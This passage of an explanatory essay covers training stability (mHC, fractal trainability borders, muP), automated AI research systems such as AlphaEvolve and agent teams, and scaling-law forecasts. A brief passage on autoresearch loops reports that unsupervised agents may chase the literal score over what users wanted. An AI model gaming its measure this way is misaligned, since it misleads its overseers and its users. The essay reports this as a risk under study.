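DeepSeek's researchers then tried the idea at a larger scale. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the case with four streams, where each layer uses three sets of adjustable numbers. One set combines the streams into an input for the layer, another distributes the layer's result among the streams, and the third, a four-by-four matrix A, mixes the streams with one another. In a small trial, most of the benefit came from the freedom to mix. Adding the mixing matrix reduced the error by 0.022, and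 adding the other two sets brought the total reduction to 0.027.

The same freedom caused the trouble, because after many layers the original streams have been multiplied by the product of all the matrices, and nothing kept that product near 1. In a model with 27 billion weights, the error surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000. Xie and colleagues measured how much the combined matrices could amplify a signal and found peaks of about 3,000. Small gains compound over the layers, as they do with the layer factor, so this can happen even if no single matrix is extreme.

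### Why the restricted matrices cannot amplify a signal

Xie and colleagues kept the mixing but allowed only "doubly stochastic" matrices, which have no negative entries and in which every row and every column adds up to one. mHC stands for "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", and the manifold is the set of all such matrices.

Because the entries in a row are non-negative and add up to one, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. An average can't be larger than the largest thing in it. In symbols, if aᵢⱼ is the share of old stream j in new stream i, then

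|Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ max |xⱼ|.

Each column adds up to one, so each old stream is divided completely among the new ones and the total stays the same.

It remains to show that this holds after many layers. Suppose A and B are two such matrices. Their product has no negative entries, and row i of the product adds up to

Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ(Σⱼ bₖⱼ) = Σₖ aᵢₖ = 1.

The same argument works for the columns. The product is therefore another matrix of the same kind, as is the product of a thousand such matrices. The training signal, which runs backwards, is multiplied by the same matrices with their rows and columns exchanged, so mixing can't amplify it either.

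For example, if two streams start at 10 and 0, and a matrix keeps 80% of each stream and moves 20% to the other, the values are 8 and 2 after one layer, 6.8 and 3.2 after two, and both very close to 5 after ten. The total is always 10. If the matrix instead keeps all of each stream and adds 10% of the other, two streams that both start at 10 grow by 10% per layer and are almost 14,000 times as large after 100 layers.

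The example also shows that repeated averaging makes the streams alike, which would waste the extra width, much as a layer factor below 1 makes all inputs look the same. But the network doesn't have to average strongly, since a matrix that leaves every stream unchanged also satisfies the rule. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) analyses a 43-layer version of DeepSeek-V4 that uses the method and describes its mixing as "near-identity", meaning that each stream mostly keeps its own contents.

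In practice the restriction is only approximate. The program makes every entry positive, then alternately rescales the columns and the rows so that each adds up to one. Suppose a matrix starts with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). After one round, its rows add up to one but its columns add up to about 0.90 and 1.10. With more rounds, the matrix approaches one with rows (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔). Xie and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds, and *TBP-mHC* (2026) points out that no finite number of rounds guarantees an exact result. The small errors multiply over many layers. As a result, the largest measured amplification was about 1.6 instead of 1, compared with nearly 3,000 without the restriction.

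### What the restriction cost

Xie and colleagues compared three models of 27 billion weights on eight standard tests. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Residual connections | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
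| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The restricted model, mHC, beat the unrestricted one on every test except MATH. The average score rose from 53.1 with residual connections to 56.7 with hyper-connections and 57.6 with mHC. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came with the extra freedom. The restriction added the rest and removed the surge in error. With four streams, mHC took 6.7% more training time than residual connections, and its advantage over them shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion weights.

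The unstable model did better than the ordinary one on all eight tests despite the surge. Xie and colleagues' case for the restriction is therefore partly about larger models. They cite the company's own large-scale training as evidence there, but give no separate benchmark results. They also developed the method they were testing, and some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

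The loss of freedom that Waser expected Goertzel to resist was modest here. An unrestricted four-by-four matrix has 16 independent numbers, and a doubly stochastic one has nine, since the last row and column follow from the others. The network could still learn how to mix its streams, and lost only the ability to amplify them by mixing. But designers could choose such a precise constraint only because they knew which quantity was growing and could trace its growth to a product of matrices. Nobody had a comparable diagnosis for Novamente, and Loosemore expected the fault to be much harder to locate in a complex system.

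The constraint also applies only to the mixing. Each layer still adds a new result to the streams, and the scores inside its attention units can still explode. At least one of the DeepSeek-V4 models uses mHC, yet DeepSeek also needed delayed routing and limits on internal values. A constraint can therefore fully block one cause of instability and still leave a large system unstable.

### A border that stays intricate at every scale

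People still have to choose hyperparameters, settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. If the border between values that work and values that fail were smooth, a builder could find a few points on it, connect them, and choose values on the side that works.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found that the border between training runs that settle down and runs that blow up can be far from smooth. He used a network with only 16 units in its single hidden layer and gave its two layers of weights separate learning rates. He trained it for 500 to 1,000 steps at every point on a fine grid of these rates, then zoomed in on the border, doubling the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing across scales that differed by a factor of more than ten billion.

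Sohl-Dickstein compared this to fractals such as the Mandelbrot set, which are made by applying a simple rule repeatedly and checking whether the result stays bounded. Training also repeats a rule, since each step adjusts the weights in the same way. The border was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one that used a random selection of the examples at each step. He was surprised that this randomness did not blur the fine detail.

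The dimension of a border measures how intricate it is. A smooth line has dimension 1, and a border so crumpled that it almost fills the plane has a dimension close to 2. Sohl-Dickstein's borders had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looked for similar borders in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The dimension determines how much it helps to know the learning rates more precisely. If someone knows them only to within a small error e, the share of points near the border whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to e²⁻ᴰ, where D is the dimension. On a smooth border, halving the error halves this share. With D = 1.55, which Sohl-Dickstein found when each training step used a random selection of examples, halving the share requires an error nearly five times smaller. With D = 1.98, it requires an error about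 10¹⁵ times smaller, so in practice more precision is useless.

This is close to what Loosemore feared, and it occurred in a network with just 272 weights. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found that a system can have such an unpredictable border even without many interacting parts. Adding a simple ripple to a smooth error function produced one once the ripple was strong enough to create extra dips.

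But Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the border, and that doesn't make settings well inside the stable region risky. He also chose by hand where to zoom in, and noted that some stretches of the border can't be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is almost zero, only the last layer learns, and that case has an exact solution.

Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best hyperparameters are typically close to the edge of stable training. Larger steps speed up learning until they become so large that training fails. This edge is the nearest thing here to Waser's boundary between order and chaos, and it is also where a small change does the most damage. Builders therefore have to give up some speed for a margin of safety, and choose that margin for a model that may be too expensive to train twice.

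### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

One way around this is to search with small models and transfer the result to larger ones, but the best learning rate ordinarily changes with size. Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and a training step raises every weight by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step raises the total by 10, which may be enough to destabilise the network. A learning rate that was stable in the small model can therefore be too high for the larger one.

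The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, introduced by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, corrects for this. It adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the signals by about the same amount at any size. In the example, the wider unit takes steps a hundred times smaller, so its total again rises by 0.1. For the training methods most common in language models, muP likewise divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width. The starting weights follow a different rule because they are random and partly cancel. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so muP divides their spread by that square root.

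With these rules, the best value in a narrow network is usually close to the best value in a wide one. The builder can train hundreds of small models, see where they fail, choose a value with some margin, and then train the large model only once with that value.

The method aims to keep the whole workable region in roughly the same place as the network grows, so that a point well inside it stays inside, and nobody has to map the border in the large model. It doesn't smooth the border, so it offers little protection to someone who chooses a value right at the edge, where even a slight shift of a fractal border could turn success into failure. An outcome at the edge in the small model is almost no guide to the outcome at the same point in the large one.

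Transfer also depends on the kind of growth the rules cover. The original calculation covers width, but adding layers, training for longer or changing the architecture can move the region of good settings in other ways. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) both describe attempts to transfer hyperparameters between models that route text among subnetworks. Novamente would have grown by adding Atoms, programs and longer chains of inference, and nobody had worked out how its settings should change with any of these.

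### Smooth training and good behaviour

Training can run smoothly and still produce a system that behaves badly, because the error that builders watch measures how closely the model matches its training signal. If the training text repeats a false claim thousands of times, the error can fall smoothly while the model learns to repeat the claim.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of a DeepSeek-V4 model, calls stable training "a prerequisite for meaningful downstream evaluation". This is reasonable, because a difference between two models is hard to interpret if one of them broke down halfway through training. The report's own run completed all 800 steps without skipping any, which shows that the equipment and procedure worked, but the model's answers still need to be tested separately. A run with a surge in error can also still produce the better model, as happened with hyper-connections.

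A measure meant to limit extreme values can make behaviour worse. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself. Some training runs used clipping, which caps large values, and each had a matching run without it. Every 25 updates, both models attempted problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. All the models trained with clipping fell into repetitive loops far more often than the original model, so many of their answers never reached a solution. The models trained without clipping looped about as often as the original, but some still solved fewer problems, so leaving out clipping did not prevent all the harm from training.

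## Whether systems can tune and redesign themselves

When large training runs became unstable at Moonshot and DeepSeek, engineers found the faults and chose the remedies. Goertzel expected an AGI to do much of this work on itself, while Loosemore replied that tuning would never make a system give up a bad design. How far they disagree depends on what the system is changing. The system may adjust numbers, such as the rate at which one of Novamente's Atoms loses importance. It may choose or rearrange components its builders supplied, for example by giving a problem to MOSES instead of to inference. Or it may replace the basic way it stores knowledge. A system built on truth values would have to do this to become the kind Loosemore preferred.

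### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. People usually have to retune such programs for each new kind of task, partly because reward sizes vary so much. Success may be worth one point in one game and 10,000 in another, and a setting that works for the first can make learning fail in the second.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented DreamerV3, a program that largely avoids this. They applied it with one set of hyperparameters to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. By their own measurements, it matched or beat most of the programs that experts had specialised for those tasks. *Nature* published a later version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), which makes the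 same claim.

DreamerV3 has three neural networks. A world model learns to predict what the program's actions will lead to, a critic judges how good the predicted outcomes are, and an actor chooses the actions. All three have to cope with quantities of unknown size, so the program rescales many of these with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. If a network predicts zero and the right answer is 1,000, an ordinary squared error makes the correction 1,000 times as strong as it would be if the right answer were 1. With symlog, the correction is only ten times as strong. For rewards and the critic's judgements, the program also spreads its prediction over a fixed set of bins, so that the strength of the correction doesn't depend on the size of the number.

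DreamerV3 also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which keeps it exploring. This bonus would be negligible if rewards ran into the thousands, so the program divides rewards by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the total rewards it has recently predicted. If the gap is less than 1, it leaves the rewards unchanged, because enlarging them would mostly enlarge noise in a task where it has found hardly any reward yet.

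Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, and each removal lowered average performance. The largest loss came from changing the objective that keeps the world model's internal descriptions both informative and predictable, followed by removing the rescaling of total rewards and the use of bins. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, so someone who tested on only a few tasks could easily have discarded a technique that other tasks needed. In a separate test, the program depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and less on learning to predict rewards.

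Most of this comes from constraints that the designers built in. The symlog curve is the same for every task and never changes. Hafner and colleagues also stopped earlier spikes in the training error by mixing 1% uniform randomness into some predictions, so that the world model could never be completely certain. Dividing by recent rewards is self-tuning, but only of the simple kind that a thermostat does. People chose the percentiles and the size of the exploration bonus, after failing to find stable hyperparameters for several alternative methods.

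DreamerV3 therefore supports Goertzel's claim that a tuner can be far simpler than the system it tunes. It supports Waser at least as much, since well-chosen constraints removed most of the need for tuning. More self-tuning can still help. *HarmonyDream* (2023) calls symlog "static" and adds a method that keeps rebalancing the parts of the world model's error during training. This method improved DreamerV3's results, most clearly in Minecraft.

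*Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drone navigation, offers a modest outside check. It first compared several network sizes for a world model in the style of DreamerV3, then found that the same configuration worked in different environments without retuning. These environments were much more alike than Atari and Minecraft. People chose the architecture and training settings, and that choice mattered far more than the environment did.

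### AlphaEvolve

A system that can edit programs can do more than adjust numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a search in which language models write candidate programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. The language models receive some of the better programs found so far and propose changes to them. The evaluator scores the results, a database stores them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which ones to show the language models next. Novamente's MOSES worked similarly, but AlphaEvolve's language models have learned from a great deal of human code and can propose large, coherent changes.

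Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which Google reported made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that. Google also reported that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

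Here a system improved the training of its own successors, though in a very limited sense. Splitting a multiplication into different pieces changes how fast the computer gets the answer but not what the model computes, so Gemini's way of representing knowledge stayed the same. AlphaEvolve made broader changes to a separate program that searches for ways to multiply matrices. In a series of 15 changes, it altered that program's training method, starting weights and measure of error.

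A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks while also improving its quality. This too is a company claim, and it comes without details of the starting code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is a partial outside check on the general method. Its open-source system, which is of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. That makes it unlikely that the method works only inside Google, but it is not evidence about the savings in Gemini's training.

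### Agents that improve training code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model the same test. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

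These are also a developer's measurements of its own models. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Gemini's 1% illustrates this, since experts had already worked hard on its code. But because the task stayed the same, the rise from three to 52 is good evidence that the models became much better at this kind of work.

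Other agents change the model that the code trains as well as the code's speed. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published a training script of about 630 lines and let agents run hundreds of unattended experiments on it. An agent edits the script, trains a small language model, checks the score and keeps the change if the score improves. This is close to Ratcliff's 2007 proposal that an AGI should change its parameters, check the changes and reflect on whether they had worked.

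In one accepted change from *AutoScientists* (2026), which used the same script, an agent widened the model from 512 to 768 units, raising the number of weights from 50 million to 94 million. The error on new text fell by only about 0.4%. The change also improved the learning rate, because the script linked it to the width. Although the architecture grew, this was still tuning, because the agent changed one number that a person had already made adjustable.

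Some agents have gone beyond tuning such numbers to designing architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that their system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures they call state of the art, about one for every 17 experiments. All were versions of linear attention, a family of designs the researchers had picked in advance.

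### A team of agents that changed a memory

The closest case to a change of representation also comes from linear attention. In ordinary attention, a language model keeps a record of every earlier word, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention compresses that record into a memory of fixed size, and a designer must choose the form of that memory.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a description of a different scientific background and kept its own notes. The agents started from an existing design called GDN2, whose memory is a matrix that returns different information for different queries. In 80 rounds, they trained and tested 63 new designs. The best one, CFDN, adds a second memory, a vector that contributes the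 same information to every query.

To see the possible benefit, suppose the memory has to return 101, 102 and 103 for three different queries. The vector can store 102, which leaves the matrix to store only −1, 0 and 1. When CFDN makes a wrong prediction, it corrects the vector first and then uses the matrix to correct any remaining error.

The agents arrived at this order through a failure. One agent proposed the vector, building on a published design, and two others refined it. The next version corrected the matrix first, which improved the prediction of text but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent studied that result and reversed the order. Liu and colleagues then compared GDN2 with CFDN at two sizes, giving both about the same amount of training computation:

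| Test | GDN2, about 150 million weights | CFDN, about 150 million | GDN2, about 1.3 billion | CFDN, about 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty predicting Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (% correct) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts planted in a text (% correct) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

CFDN did better on all three tests at the larger size, but mostly by small margins, and nobody outside the project has confirmed the results yet. The team's organisation also seemed to matter. On the score that guided the search, which was set to zero for GDN2, the full team reached 1.04, a team without the scientific backgrounds reached 0.54, and a team whose members lost their private notes between rounds reached 0.56. Each version of the team was apparently run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

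The agents changed the form of a memory, which they could not have done just by adjusting GDN2's numbers. But people had listed the memory's form among the things the agents could change. People also chose GDN2 as the starting point, fixed the depth and width of the surrounding network, wrote the agents' backgrounds, set the score, and ruled out any design that took 20% longer per training step. The model the agents were redesigning was small and separate from the one they ran on.

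### What a good score makes possible

All these searches used a score that a computer could calculate quickly and that usually rose as results improved. The scoring speed limits the number of attempts. A test that takes five minutes allows 288 attempts a day, while one that takes a month allows 12 a year. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls AlphaEvolve's evaluator the "fitness function" and says the user typically provides it. Porter's doubt in 2007 was about evolutionary search without such a measure, so the recent successes don't resolve it.

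Finding a good measure of solutions can be most of the work. Google DeepMind said that it set up most of its mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes them leaving the search for solutions to the system but spending many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid ones. Both accounts may be right, because only some mathematical problems come with an obvious score.

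The designs the search finds also depend on how it scores them. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. Its best design was much better than CFDN on one of two collections of text, but worse on the other and worse at common sense and retrieval. Even their broader score was an imperfect guide. On the quick retrieval test used during the search, CFDN scored 50% and GDN2 scored 29%. On the full test, in which the models had to write out their answers, CFDN scored only 30%, compared with 26% for GDN2.

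A searcher may also exploit such gaps. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a loop like Karpathy's makes hundreds of consecutive decisions unsupervised, and may pursue the literal measure instead of what its users wanted. If an AGI redesigned itself, a flaw in the measure could become part of the design.

### Research questions without a reliable score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents where no such score existed. They used the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as if they were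 submissions to a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. Both agents had begun with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and unconvincing tests, and settled on weaker ones. One tried six approaches in the first 14 hours and did not change course in the remaining 110 hours of its original time.

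The agents did have a rough measure of their papers' quality, because another AI reviewed every draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human graders. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Knowing that a paper was bad didn't show them which large change would make it good, so they lacked the kind of direction that a gradient gives when training a network.

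Kirgis and colleagues also tried a form of redesign by asking a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the failures of earlier trial runs and improve the software that organised the agents' work. It made sweeping changes based on single cases, and none of the changes seemed to solve the underlying problems.

The study covered only two research questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. Liu and colleagues used a newer model and saw an agent learn from a bad result, but in a search with clear scores. So it isn't yet clear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the scoring.

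Anthropic has some evidence of better judgement in its models, though it is hard to interpret. In 129 research sessions, the company found a moment when a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says people are still much better at choosing goals.

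### How far this answers Loosemore

Tuning alone still can't make a system replace its truth values with a method its builders left out. But a system that writes programs can do so in principle, which gives it the flexibility in design that Loosemore had called for. A stored truth value and a function that calculates one when needed are both code, so a language model can propose deleting the first and adding the second in a single step. A half-changed design would probably work worse than the old or the new one, so a search that moved by small steps would reject it.

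The harder part of his challenge is whether the system could find out that it should make the change. Suppose, as he feared, that truth values fail only in large systems, so that a design with them scores 80 when small and 40 when large, while a design without them scores 70 when small and 90 when large. A search that tests only small systems will always keep the truth values, however freely it can rewrite its code. Testing large systems would reveal the fault, but each test would be slow and expensive, and the successes so far have depended on getting scores quickly.

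None of the systems described here has, on its own, abandoned a basic assumption about how it represents knowledge. CFDN comes closest, but it kept the old matrix and added to it. Kirgis and colleagues also list the Darwin Gödel Machine, a project in which coding agents modify their own code. People chose the two programming tests used to determine which versions survive, and some parts of the search stay fixed. AI as a whole has moved from symbols with truth values towards networks whose numbers nobody interprets, but human researchers made that change.

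How much this counts against Goertzel depends partly on which decisions belong to the basic design and which are details. Porter had asked Loosemore for examples of his "framework" and "implementation" decisions. Agents have already changed the framework of a small model if the form of a memory is part of the framework, but they are far from doing so if only something like abandoning neural networks would count.

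The new systems are also closer to Loosemore's own method, in which designers test many possible mechanisms, than to Goertzel's idea of a mind whose parts keep one another in tune. AlphaEvolve and the agent teams automate much of that testing.

Researchers could test Loosemore's challenge directly by building a system, based on truth values, that works with few facts but fails with many. They could give agents enough computing power to run it at both sizes and ask them to fix it without telling them what is wrong. If the agents repeatedly traced the failure to the truth values and replaced them, they would have done what Loosemore thought tuning could never do.

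## Whether a large system can be predicted from smaller ones

Porter expected builders to learn about large systems from smaller ones, and Loosemore doubted that the small ones would reveal enough. Developers of language models now face this question whenever they plan a training run that is too expensive to repeat. How much they can learn from small runs depends on whether they want to predict the model's average error, its ability on a particular task, or its conduct, meaning what it does with its abilities when people give it work.

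### Average error

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and one of 10% gives 2.3. Developers average the error over a large amount of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this average from the model's size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it.

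The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted the final errors with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer.

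Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their refit gives

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with 0.7 billion weights and 14 billion tokens of text, N^0.3478 is about 1,192, so the size term is 482.01/1,192, or 0.404. The data term is 0.405 by the same method, and the predicted error is 2.627. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so each row of this table takes 100 times as much computation as the row above it.

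| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 0.404 | 0.405 | 2.627 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

At an error of 2.627, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 7%, and at 1.974, about 14%. The constant alone corresponds to 16%, which is the upper limit for any model size or amount of data.

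The formula also helps developers divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. A model with 70 billion weights and only 14 billion tokens would take as much computation to train as the one in the middle row, but its predicted error is 2.304 instead of 2.173, because the data term stays at 0.405. The division is best when making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter would leave the predicted error unchanged, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Both products are about 0.028 in the bottom row, so that model, with 20 tokens per weight, is close to the best division. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the budget because α and β are nearly equal.

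A forecast can still go wrong if the curve is fitted badly. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original constants did not match the original data well, and one of Hoffmann's co-authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. For the smallest model in the table, the original constants (before rounding) predict an error of 2.628, almost the same as the refit. For the largest, they predict 1.921, while the refit predicts 1.974. Two formulas can therefore give nearly the same predictions for small models but different ones for a model that takes 10,000 times as much computation. The early stopping also made the original formula's margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

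OpenAI tested a forecast of this kind on a much larger model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, it used the curve to predict the model's final error on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or training method, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and a company whose forecast had failed might not have reported it. Even so, predicting the average error of a large training run was practical by 2023.

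This counts against Loosemore's warning in its most general form. GPT-4 had an enormous number of interdependent nonlinear parts, yet its average error followed a simple curve that researchers had already found using small systems. However, they found the curve by training many systems and recording the results, much as Loosemore had advised, rather than by deriving it from the rules for individual units.

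A model's average error can also follow its predicted curve while something important goes wrong. If the error on one token in a thousand doubles from 2 to 4, the average rises by only 0.002. A fault that affects a few rare decisions could therefore go unnoticed in the average error, which is the quantity developers predict best.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues, at Google and elsewhere, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes and rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam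 questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

One of their examples shows that a smaller system can be a misleading guide to a larger one. Even with 175 billion weights, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion weights and no such change. GPT-3's developers had doubted a design that only needed to be larger, the reverse of Loosemore's fear that builders would keep enlarging a design that could never work.

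In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems.

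If that is the whole explanation, developers can predict p from small models and use it to calculate the figure for complete answers. But the calculation magnifies any error in p. If the forecast for p is 95% and the true figure is 93%, the forecast for complete answers will be 60% when the true figure is 48%.

The choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation for the reported jumps. Wei and colleagues had already noted that scoring without partial credit can hide steady progress, but they also found jumps in multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right. A smoother measure can also hide a real change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to measuring only the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Suppose this probability rises from 1% to 10% while the probability of a wrong option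 rises from 2% to 20%. The measure improves tenfold, but the wrong option is still twice as likely as the correct one. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the jumps but not others, which also appear in continuous measures and inside the networks.

### Forecasts for single tasks

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a test of ability as well as its average error. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, the company predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a collection called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI showed in detail and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

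This method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail if it gets only one, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. More attempts don't help if the model's chance is zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's approach to tests that allow several attempts per problem, and treats the number of attempts as a setting researchers can adjust to make forecasts more reliable.

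Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often such forecasts could work. They took results for 46 tasks from an earlier study and compared each model's score with its average error on text. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, the score fell as the error shrank, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

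Small changes in the experiment could alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's results went up and down while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure average error could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models.

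These results leave open whether the 61% of abilities are predictable in principle. Some curves had no visible trend only because the models were too similar. The models in one of the two studies had at most a billion weights, far fewer than current systems, and Lourie and colleagues expected that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports one such improvement, finding that models trained on the same data with equal average error tend to have equal abilities, even when their sizes or architectures differ. Developers who change the data while scaling up cannot rely on this relationship.

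### When the same training gives different results

Researchers usually train only one large model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks doing well and others failing almost completely. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

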